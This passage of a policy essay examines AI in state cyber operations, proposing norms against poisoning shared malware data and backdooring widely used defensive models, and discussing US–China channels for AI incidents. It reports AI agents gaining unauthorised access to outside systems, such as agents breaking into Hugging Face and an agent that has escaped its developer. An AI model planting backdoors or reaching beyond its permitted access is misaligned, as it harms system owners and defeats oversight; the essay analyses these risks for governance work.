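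In 2026 American policy moved towards more operations. Rudd did not use the term "persistent engagement" in his April statement, but he said Cyber Command was in "daily contact" with malicious actors and that the White House's new strategy, published in March, gave it more latitude. He told senators that the United States had carried out more than 8,000 cyber missions in 2025, 25% more than in 2020, according to *US cyber, special Operations, central to modern war* on the Indian news site Mangalorean.com. That total does not show how many missions involved breaking into a rival's networks.

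The March strategy is also unusually open about American offensive capabilities, according to CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*. In September, Defense One reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) that officials were previewing a Pentagon strategy that would plan cyber operations alongside airstrikes. A rival that expects the two to be planned together has more reason to treat an intrusion as the first stage of an air campaign.

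The record since 2018 fits more than one explanation. Sutton called China's intent in cyberspace "undeterred" and said that its hackers persisted even after the United States discovered them. She concluded that American operators needed more options. Someone who shares Hoffman's doubt could argue that American operations encourage Chinese ones. China might also want access to American infrastructure for a war over Taiwan, regardless of what Cyber Command did. Eight years of this doctrine have not led to a war between the two countries, which is evidence against the more alarming view.

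A shortage of skilled people may now restrain American operations more than any rule does. Sutton said in September that military requests for cyber operations far exceeded what the force could supply (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). The think tank CFR, in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats That Matter Most*, doubts that Cyber Command can support a war while stepping up its other campaigns. AI could ease the shortage. Part of the US Army's cyber command has "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team, a defensive unit, made up of AI agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

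Using private companies involves more people in offensive operations, and those people may not be subject to military rules. An August 2026 presidential memorandum authorised vetted American companies to carry out offensive operations against foreign cybercriminals, according to Mondaq's *Declassified*. Rudd says the Kremlin at least tolerates criminal groups that indirectly serve the Russian state. A company that breaks into such a group's servers might therefore interfere with something Moscow considers its own. The United States would also need to apply any rules on approval and spill-over to these companies.

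### The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails".

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing the understanding in three ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The first version could cover almost everything a military model does, while the last could let a model make many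 decisions without a human once an operation had begun.

VOA reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included the understanding. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, did issue a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to A News in *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent's remarks also left unclear whether the two sides had agreed a written mechanism or a schedule for further talks, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI*.

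The American and Chinese governments have not defined a "major military action", so it is unclear whether an automated defensive response would count as one. The table applies the broadest phrase and a narrower one to four examples.

| Automated response | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" |
|---|---|---|
| A power company's agent blocks hostile traffic | Probably not covered, because the company is civilian | Not covered |
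| A military agent disconnects an infected laptop on its own network | Covered, if read literally | Almost certainly not covered |
| A military agent wipes a foreign server used in an attack | Covered | Unclear, and may depend on what else the server does |
| A military agent disables a rival's air defence network in reply to an intrusion | Covered | Almost certainly covered |

Read literally, "any military decisions" would forbid things the United States already does. In January, a senior Cyber Command general told senators that AI was already automating some defensive actions so that staff could concentrate on high-value decisions, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon sells 'Cyber Command 2.0' overhaul*. Bessent probably did not mean to ban that. In the same interview he said the best defence against cyber attacks that use Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead, which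 suggests that he saw cyber defence as part of the competition. The narrower reading is therefore more plausible, but it leaves the case of the foreign server unclear.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a conflict. The wiped server would be a useful scenario, because a mistaken response could destroy a neutral country's data and look like an attack.

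Either government could settle the case for its own forces by forbidding its agents to act outside its networks unless a person approves. A rival might find a foreign agent in its network records, just as it might find that Green had broken its promise about where its agents operate, but the records would not show who, if anyone, had approved the agent's actions.

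## Norms against the most dangerous operations

A state that restrains its own hackers can still be attacked by others. Purple could forbid its spies to alter other countries' defensive models, then find that a third state had planted a backdoor in one of its own models. In January 2021 Hoffman wrote that it was time to explore "forms of mutual restraint" on the most destabilising operations against machine learning. His presentation that August also recommended international norms for offensive cyber operations. His scenarios are specific enough to turn into rules that governments could accept or reject, though he didn't draft any himself.

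### Norms, treaties and existing law

A norm is a shared, usually non-binding expectation of how states should behave. A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds the states that join it. Customary international law binds states even without a written agreement, and develops from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it.

The difference between a legal obligation and a norm matters most when a state breaks one. If Purple breaks a legal obligation to Green, Green may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending its own duties to Purple under a trade agreement. If Purple breaks only a norm, Green may respond only with acts that are already legal, such as expelling diplomats or refusing visas.

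Governments sometimes disagree about whether a rule is a norm or a law. Since 2015 they have agreed that they should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber operations. The March 2026 CircleID commentary *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* treats this as a binding legal duty, but the British government argued in 2021 that state practice did not yet establish such a duty for cyberspace.

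Existing law restricts some operations against defensive models, mostly in war. In July 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told UN delegates that military cyber operations in armed conflict must comply with humanitarian law. The ICRC's *Global Mechanism on ICTs* statement acknowledges that states have not settled some questions. The ICRC particularly wants them to discuss operations that damage data or systems without physical destruction, which would include corrupting a malware detector.

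In peacetime, international law largely tolerates spying. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that customary law does not prohibit espionage as such, according to the think tank Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025). Copying a rival's detector may therefore be legal. States could still agree a norm against it without negotiating inspections or getting a treaty through their parliaments.

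### What the UN norms already cover

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. The General Assembly called on all member states to follow them, and two UN groups reaffirmed them in 2021. Four norms cover things that defensive models depend on, although none mentions machine learning.

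| What states should do | How it applies to defensive models | Gap in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid intentionally damaging critical infrastructure or impairing its services to the public | Rules out sabotaging a detector to cause a blackout | Leaves out entering the network, copying the detector or weakening it while the power stays on |
| Take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain, and try to prevent harmful hidden functions | A backdoor is a harmful hidden function | Doesn't directly forbid a state to plant one abroad, and doesn't mention training data |
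| Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share available remedies | A vendor needs such reports to improve its detector | Gives little guidance on flaws that have no full remedy |
| Avoid harming the information systems of other states' authorised emergency response teams | Rules out corrupting a model on a team's own computers | Unclear on a vendor's model that the team uses, or on theft |

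Another weakness of the infrastructure norm is that it covers only activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a state that considers its operation lawful can argue that the norm does not apply. States also decide for themselves what counts as critical infrastructure, and some keep their lists secret. Interface points out that German cyber security law covers only some hospitals. Read literally, the norm might therefore permit an attack on a small German hospital, although patients could die. It is also unclear whether a security company counts as critical infrastructure if forty power companies use its detector.

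The 2021 experts' report came closer to a rule on backdoors by suggesting that governments consider measures to prohibit harmful hidden functions in products. But this was an option for national policy, and it did not commit intelligence agencies to stop planting such functions.

In 2025 a UN working group agreed on the importance of securing AI systems, and on specific considerations for the data used to train them, according to *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*. The article argues that AI does not require new norms, because existing ones can apply to it when they concern behaviour and intent. This approach works for an attack that causes a blackout by deceiving an AI system, since the result is the same whichever software the attacker fooled. It works less well for copying or quietly weakening a model, which may cause no visible harm for years. Governments could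 partly close this gap by agreeing on how to interpret existing norms, for example by declaring that a response team's "information systems" include its models and training data.

### Four candidate norms

Three of the candidates below come from scenarios in Hoffman's paper. The last extends the UN norm on response teams.

| Candidate | What it would forbid | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
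| No poisoning of shared security data | Adding manipulated or falsely labelled samples to collections that defenders in several countries use | Reading the collections and uploading genuine malware |
| No backdoors in widely used models | Planting hidden behaviour in a model that anyone can download or that a vendor sells in several countries | Copying the model, or planting a backdoor in one that only a rival's armed forces use |
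| No sabotage of defences that guard critical civilian services | Altering, disabling or mistraining a model that protects services such as power, water or hospitals | Spying on the operator and copying the model |
| No attacks on response teams' models | Altering, disabling or mistraining a model that an authorised team uses | Spying on the team |

All four norms define a breach by what happens to the model or its data, because investigators can sometimes establish that somebody changed a file but can rarely establish why. A norm is also more likely to last if victims can discover breaches and identify who committed them. It has to leave room for spying, which no major power will give up, and each state should have more to lose from other states' breaches than it could gain from its own.

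### Poisoning shared security data

The poisoning norm is the easiest to define because it can prohibit uploading files built to mislead defenders' models without prohibiting uploads of real malware, which help defenders. Researchers who submit harmless test files could be an awkward case, but exempting tests they announce to the collection's owner beforehand would cover most of them.

Detecting a breach of these norms depends on how careful the attacker was. The suspicious samples on VirusTotal stood out because so many similar files arrived at once, but an attacker who added a few dozen well-made files over a year might go unnoticed. Attributing a breach is even harder, since anyone can submit a file.

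Spies would give up little, because they learn more from reading a collection than from corrupting it. They would lose one way to plant a backdoor in a detector, but they could still look for existing weaknesses.

Countries whose security companies train on the same data, as many do, have a strong incentive to comply. The incentive is weaker for a state with a separate security industry and its own malware collections. A poor, isolated state with few networks to protect might have almost no reason to comply.

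### Backdoors in widely used models

A ban on backdoors in widely used models would prevent the most far-reaching harm, but it is the hardest of the four to enforce. A partial precedent dates from 2018, when the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and other experts, proposed that nobody should tamper with products in development or production if this could substantially impair the stability of cyberspace. Interface counts this among the existing norms that operators can most easily apply. The stability condition leaves room for tampering with a single target's equipment, and the word "widely" would likewise leave room for a backdoor in a single target's model.

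Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor, and finding one may not prove sabotage, because models also learn harmful shortcuts by accident, as Cylance's did. A state accused of planting a backdoor could claim that the model had learned the flaw on its own. Records of the training data might disprove that, if the developer kept them.

Spying is the main obstacle to this norm. Intelligence agencies want hidden ways past detectors that hundreds of companies use, and the norm would require them to give these up.

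Some states have reasons to accept the ban. If investigators found a state's backdoor in a model that one of its companies sold abroad, foreign customers might abandon all of that country's models. The United States and China both have a large commercial interest in avoiding this. States also run the risk that other hackers will find and use the backdoor. An agency that expects never to be caught may still ignore both risks.

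### Sabotage of defences that guard civilian services

For civilian services, states could avoid the problem of secret national lists by naming the protected services directly, such as electricity, drinking water and hospitals of any size. A harder problem is that the same detector may protect both a power company and an air base. If Purple corrupts the vendor's model to reach the air base, it also weakens the power company's defences and breaks the norm. Military planners would object that the norm therefore protects the base as well.

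If the vendor signs its models, operators have a reasonable chance of discovering direct tampering, but not of discovering mistraining. Governments also investigate intrusions into infrastructure more thoroughly than most other intrusions, and five governments pooled their findings on Volt Typhoon.

The exemption for spying creates the biggest gap. Purple could copy the model that protects Green's grid, and practise against the copy, without breaking the norm. Interface is stricter and considers operations against electrical grid networks "inherently irresponsible", even if the intruder does nothing after getting in. It accepts that states may tolerate some political espionage against other infrastructure companies. A ban on any access would suit power and water best, because their control networks hold few secrets that a spy could want for any purpose other than preparing an attack.

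Every state has a grid to protect, so each has some reason to comply. But a government that expects a war may value the ability to switch off its enemy's power more than it fears losing its own. States would be most tempted to break the norm in the months before a war, when Green would most need it.

### Response teams' models

A norm against attacking response teams' models would be the easiest to adopt because states have already agreed to protect the teams' systems. States could publish a list of the teams it covers. Listing the UK's NCSC would be awkward because it is part of GCHQ, which also spies on other countries, and a rival might argue that anything on GCHQ's computers is a fair target. The United States could more easily list CISA, which is separate from the NSA.

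The UN norm also forbids states from using their teams for malicious activity abroad. The same condition should apply to the models, so a detector would lose its protection if the team let the country's military hackers use it to prepare attacks.

Response teams are better than most organisations at noticing intruders and keeping evidence. Spies would lose little under a norm that forbids only tampering, because they could still steal the team's list of victims and unrepaired weaknesses. States benefit from one another's teams because the teams exchange warnings across borders. In a crisis, however, an attacker would gain a good deal by disabling the team trying to stop the attack.

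Of the four candidates, the norms on response teams and shared data seem the best to start with. The first adds a few words to an existing agreement, and the second requires spies to give up very little. The ban on backdoors would be more valuable than either, but governments are unlikely to accept it while they believe they can plant backdoors undetected.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

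The United States and China have agreed to restrain their hackers before. American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole designs and business plans for the benefit of Chinese companies. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers, and by the following summer it was considering sanctions. On 25 September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The commitment did not cover ordinary espionage. G20 leaders endorsed a similar commitment that November.

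In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in successful intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye linked it to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and pressure from Washington. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts to break into American technology and pharmaceutical companies within weeks of the announcement.

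In November 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, but that attacks had fallen dramatically after it. The following month the United States charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and their customers, and accused China of breaking its commitment. China denied it. The agreement may have reduced theft for a year or two, sped up a decline that was already under way, or encouraged the hackers to hide better. There is not enough public evidence to tell which.

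The agreement was acceptable partly because it did not restrict spying for national security, and the threat of sanctions gave China a reason to sign. Its main weakness was that it defined the offence by purpose. A stolen turbine design might help an air force or a manufacturer, and the victim usually can't tell which. The four candidates avoid this problem because they depend on whether somebody changed a model or its data. However, compliance would be harder to check. Security companies could count intrusions before and after September 2015, but nobody can count poisoned datasets in the same way.

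Neither government has built much on the agreement since. The Trump–Xi summit of May 2026 revealed little progress on AI or cyber operations, according to an analysis listed on CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026).

### The argument over a treaty

The UN has discussed these questions in groups of experts since 2004 and, from 2019, in working groups open to all its members. In late 2025 the General Assembly set up a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, to replace them. El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, chairs it in 2026 and 2027, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. Its first full meeting took place in New York in July 2026.

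The main dispute is whether new rules should be legally binding. Russia and several other countries want them to be, while most Western states, led by the United States, insist on voluntary norms, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026). In October, Russia gave the General Assembly's disarmament committee a draft resolution favouring a binding treaty centred on national sovereignty. France said Russia's conduct was incompatible with the principles it was promoting. Ukraine accused Moscow of trying to control the Global Mechanism from outside, as PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reported. Russia called the accusations unfounded and its text neutral.

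A treaty would let Green take countermeasures if Purple broke it. But it would not make a poisoned dataset any easier to notice or trace, and it could disadvantage the states that obeyed it unless they could check whether others did too. For the four candidate norms, detecting a breach is a bigger problem than the rule's legal status, so making them voluntary would be only a small disadvantage at first.

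### What governments want from the UN

Governments also disagree about how much the UN should discuss AI. In the earlier working group, the EU and several developing countries wanted to prioritise AI threats. The United States and Israel opposed going into detail, arguing that it was outside the group's remit.

China wants new rules and a larger role for the UN. In July 2026 it submitted a position paper calling on states to prevent a cyber arms race and not to damage one another's critical infrastructure by cyber means, according to *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. China also proposed a global system for testing the cyber security risks of large AI models. At the July meeting its delegate criticised Western states for discussing the most advanced models' cyber capabilities in a small circle, and accused an unnamed country,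 clearly the United States, of including AI in its plans for offensive cyber operations.

The American delegate said the threats came from particular countries and promised to name them, starting with Iran. In the Security Council in September, the United States firmly opposed global management of AI development, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. The Russian news site CNews reported these positions in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

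The threats Russia listed in July overlap with the candidate norms. They included hidden functions in products, which developers add for intelligence agencies without telling users, and Russia cited the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in 2024. This could be an opening for a norm against backdoors, though Russia aimed the complaint mainly at Western companies. At the same meeting, EU members and several EU candidate countries accused Russia of aggressive cyber operations against them.

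Many countries outside these blocs are more concerned with keeping services running. Bangladesh, Ghana and the Pacific Islands Forum were among those that warned of threats to essential services, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026). Brazil, like France and Japan, described how AI makes attacks faster and easier. In the October debate on AI in weapons, the Non-Aligned Movement, which brings together most developing countries, insisted on human control, as did the EU. Pakistan warned that armies were already using AI to identify targets.

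UN votes on AI show how little the largest powers agree with the majority. In late 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold further talks on military AI, with the United States and Russia against. It also voted 118 to 9 to demand human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, with the United States, Russia, the UK and France against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Neither resolution deals with defensive models.

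A Russian resolution on AI and development, which a UN committee approved in November 2026, explicitly excludes military uses. It passed 79 to 57, with objections from the United States and the EU. CNews reported 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, reported 47.

The Global Mechanism is a better place to discuss the four candidates than these AI debates. Australia and Egypt lead one of its two thematic groups, which deals with new threats to critical infrastructure. ThreatCluster's *Launch of Global Mechanism on ICTs for International Security* (2026) gave 7 to 11 December 2026 as the dates for the groups' first meetings. Some delegations do not want the Mechanism to repeat AI discussions held elsewhere in the UN, so a proposal about poisoned malware collections would do better if its sponsors presented it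 as a cyber security measure.

The group may lack the technical advice it needs. Member states blocked 50 of the 92 non-governmental organisations that applied to take part in 2026, and Russia alone objected to 43, according to Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*. They warned that many incident responders and security companies would be absent. A single government can block an applicant without giving a reason. Kommersant reported that European countries had also rejected some Russian applicants. Diplomats can agree that states should not tamper with response teams' models, but they need people who run those models to define tampering.

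### The case that norms do not work

According to the CircleID commentary, decades of UN agreements have not meaningfully changed what states do. The commentary's main example is the fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims worldwide since 2020. The compounds' locations are known, and governments have long agreed not to let others use their territory this way.

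The record on infrastructure is not much better. In December 2015, five months after Russian experts agreed to the infrastructure norm, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Western governments blame Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies involvement. Volt Typhoon had been inside some American networks since at least early 2019 and was still there when Chinese experts helped reaffirm the norm in 2021. Interface also lists American malware in Russia's grid among its examples of irresponsible operations.

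The blackout in Ukraine was the kind of damage that the norm covers, but Volt Typhoon had not damaged the networks it entered, so China could deny breaking the norm even if it admitted the intrusions. More specific wording might have made that defence impossible, but it might also have changed nothing. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* concludes that China would be unlikely to obey UN limits that it thought harmed its national interests, and that the United States is resisting any such limits on its lead in AI.

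### Grounds for a collective response

Supporters of norms reply that a rule can be useful even when states break it, because it gives victims and their allies grounds to respond together. Interface argues that its standards could become "politically binding" if governments responded consistently to violations. Responses could include public accusations, criminal charges, sanctions and expulsions. In mid-July 2026, for example, the EU and the UK imposed sanctions on nine Russians and four Russian organisations over cyber attacks.

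A simple calculation shows what a collective response might add. Let G be what a state gains from breaking a norm, after subtracting any harm to its own side. Let d be the chance that somebody discovers the breach, a the chance that investigators can then show who was responsible, and C the cost of the response. Breaking the norm does not pay if:

d × a × C > G

Suppose, with invented figures, that Purple's gain G from tampering with a grid operator's detector is 5, and that the tampering has a 20% chance of discovery and, once discovered, a 50% chance of attribution. If Green responds alone and inflicts a loss of 30, Purple's expected loss is 3, which is less than its gain. If ten allies join in and raise the loss to 80, the expected loss is 8, which is more than its gain. Poisoning a malware collection might have only a 10% chance of attribution after discovery, so the same joint response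 would produce an expected loss of 1.6. Allies could not easily make up for that with harsher penalties, so a norm against poisoning would depend more on states' fear of damaging their own defences.

There is limited evidence that such responses change behaviour. The 2015 agreement is the most promising case because it followed a threat of sanctions, but Chinese intrusions were already falling. Years of Western sanctions have not ended Russian operations against Ukraine and its supporters, although nobody can tell what Russia would have done without them.

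The kind of response also matters. Interface suggests that a state may be justified in disabling an adversary's systems before malware built to disrupt industrial equipment takes full effect. If Green did this in a crisis, Purple might mistake it for the start of an attack. Sanctions and public accusations are slower, but Purple can see who is responsible for them and what they are meant to punish.

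A collective response needs support from countries outside the victim's alliance. Those countries are less likely to join if the accuser's own hackers have planted malware in another country's power grid.

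## Communicating during an incident or crisis

Norms may give Green grounds to respond once it knows what Purple did. But on the night of the discovery, Green's leaders need a quick way to ask what Purple's hackers were doing on the contractor's servers. A crisis communication channel is a contact arranged in advance through which states can warn, ask and explain during an incident. It needs five things:

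- people on duty at any hour who understand the sender's language and know whom to wake;
- an agreed trigger, so that neither side misreads the other's silence about an event that it never thought worth reporting;
- a way to confirm who sent the message;
- a minimum content, so that the first message is useful;
- an agreed follow-up, such as an acknowledgement within an hour and a fuller answer by a set time.

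It has become harder to be sure who is calling. In March 2022 hoaxers posing as Ukraine's prime minister reached the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, by video call. In 2025 somebody used AI to imitate the voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to at least three foreign ministers. Governments can verify callers by exchanging codes beforehand or by ringing back on a number they already hold. The channel should also run on equipment separate from the networks officials may need to discuss, because Purple's own malware detector might quarantine a warning that Green sent by ordinary email.

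### Engineers, diplomats and leaders

Technical contacts usually work at national computer emergency response teams. They can exchange internet addresses and malware samples within minutes, and engineers on both sides can check them. But an engineer on Purple's response team probably does not know what Purple's spies were doing, and may not be allowed to discuss it. Diplomats can ask what a government intended and pass on a formal answer, but this usually takes longer. A leaders' hotline connects the people who can order an operation to stop, though they generally know the least about the technical details of the incident.

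A serious incident may require contact between technical teams, diplomats and national leaders in one night. One country's engineers could ask the other's response team about a suspicious address while its diplomats ask the other's foreign ministry for an explanation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

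The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 carried written messages, which gave each side time to translate and think. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying there only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. The Soviet navy could watch the carriers for itself, so Johnson's message was useful because it explained why the aircraft were flying. Green similarly has evidence of the intrusion but not of the reason for it.

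### The record of hotlines and directories

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to three links for communicating about cyber incidents. The two countries' response teams would exchange technical information about malware. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, round-the-clock offices that had handled arms control notifications since 1988, would also carry messages about cyber incidents. The White House's cybersecurity coordinator would have a direct telephone line to a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

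On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the Obama administration used the risk reduction centres to warn Moscow against interfering. American officials later described the reply as noncommittal, and the centres gave Washington no way to compel an explanation. WikiLeaks went on publishing emails that Russian hackers had stolen, but US agencies found no sign that Russia had tampered with the vote count. The warning may have discouraged tampering, or Russia may never have planned any. In April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an official of Russia's Security Council said that Washington had closed the two countries' channel for cyber talks.

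Lists of contacts are cheaper and cover more countries. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States, Russia and Ukraine, agreed 11 voluntary confidence-building measures for cyberspace in 2013 and five more in 2016. Under one measure, members name a contact for incidents, and OSCE staff check whether the contacts respond. Hackers cut off power in Ukraine in 2015, two years after the OSCE agreed the first measures. That is weak evidence against contact lists, because they can help clear up a misunderstanding but can't stop a government from launching a deliberate attack.

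The UN opened a global directory in May 2024, and more than 100 states have named diplomatic or technical contacts for it. UN staff periodically send a test message to see who answers. The test can reveal that an official has retired and nobody reads the mailbox. It doesn't show whether the new official could get an answer from a defence ministry within an hour, as Green would need.

The United States and China have had direct lines for years, but Beijing has sometimes declined to use them. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would talk to him. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the defence ministers. China refused, and its defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere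 for a conversation.

Chinese officials have also argued that the United States could avoid dangerous encounters by keeping its ships and aircraft away from China's coast. By that reasoning, a reliable hotline mainly makes it safer for the United States to take risks. Beijing could likewise argue that American hackers should stay out of its power grid, and refuse to discuss how to manage their presence.

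### The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel specifically for AI incidents. They had held formal talks on AI risks in May 2024, and later that year agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, a two-year freeze followed, until President Trump's visit to China in May 2026 led to an agreement to start a regular dialogue.

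Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for the incident channel in talks the weekend before President Xi's state visit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks, held alongside trade consultations, as candid, in-depth and constructive. The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

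The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The American one is a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose main points appear in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese one is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but they differ in other ways:

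- The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said that both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout.
- The White House said the two countries had "established" the dialogue and that the next exchange would take place by November 2026. The Chinese ministry wrote that the two sides "agree on the establishment" of the dialogue and that the next exchange would take place in November.
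- The Chinese ministry added that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The American points that Tulsa Today reprinted don't include it.

The choice of name could affect what the channel covers. Most people would call a malware detector AI, but few would call it super intelligence. If Green and Purple had signed the American wording, Purple could argue that the channel did not cover a fault in Green's detector. The military memorandum may be more useful for defensive models, since an armed force that finds a foreign agent on its network will want to talk to another armed force. Neither government has published the memorandum's text.

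Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. A narrow alert line fits within that political limit more easily than shared rules or inspections would.

Bessent said in a New York speech on 10 November that the dialogue should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what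 would happen after an alert.

Bessent described warnings that each side would send about its own models. Such warnings would suit a developer whose agent has escaped, but they leave out a victim who wants to ask a question. Green would be asking Purple a question, since Green's own model has done nothing to anyone.

It is unclear when the dialogue began. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, declined to say when it would first meet or whether senior officials would attend, and referred a reporter to the responsible department, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. In November the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, had already chaired a first round in September. It also reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round and had held several preparatory discussions on the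 agenda and participants. A meeting on that date would meet the timetable in both texts, but it could easily end without agreement on who answers the channel.

At the Shenzhen meeting in November, Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* described promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. The chip dispute suggests the kind of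 tension the channel would have to withstand.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at CFR, thinks the modest September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also favour modest aims. They propose a narrow exchange of technical practice that excludes export controls, with delegations of senior officials and technical experts. They point to the 2024 meeting in Geneva, which stalled. The same pairing would suit the channel itself, which needs engineers to judge alerts and officials to act on them.

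### What would count as an incident

Several American experts told VOA what they thought should trigger a message. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. The American proposal in September referred to national security threats. The table applies these three tests to two real incidents and two imagined ones.

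| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm | National security threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, an American company | Yes | Probably not | Arguable |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian government health data portal | No, because Australia is a third country | Probably not | Australia might say so, but it is not part of the channel |
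| An American agent enters a Chinese hospital's network and changes nothing | Yes | No | The two governments would probably disagree |
| A defensive agent disables a Chinese server that an attacker had used, and a port stops work | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The access test would have the best chance of catching an incident early, but it could produce many messages. If duty officers receive a trivial alert every week, they may be slow to react to a serious one. The harm test avoids this, but it would not trigger a message about an agent that had entered a hospital's network and not yet done any damage. The two governments could use both tests by reporting every case of unauthorised access to technical contacts and involving diplomats only when there is harm or suspected hostile intent.

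Sisson divided incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is useful after an investigation, but it is a poor trigger for communication because a victim can't tell at first which kind of incident it is facing.

### When the developer does not know

Triolo also argued that neither government could run such a channel without domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff, either in existing safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Two incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems in 2026 support his argument.

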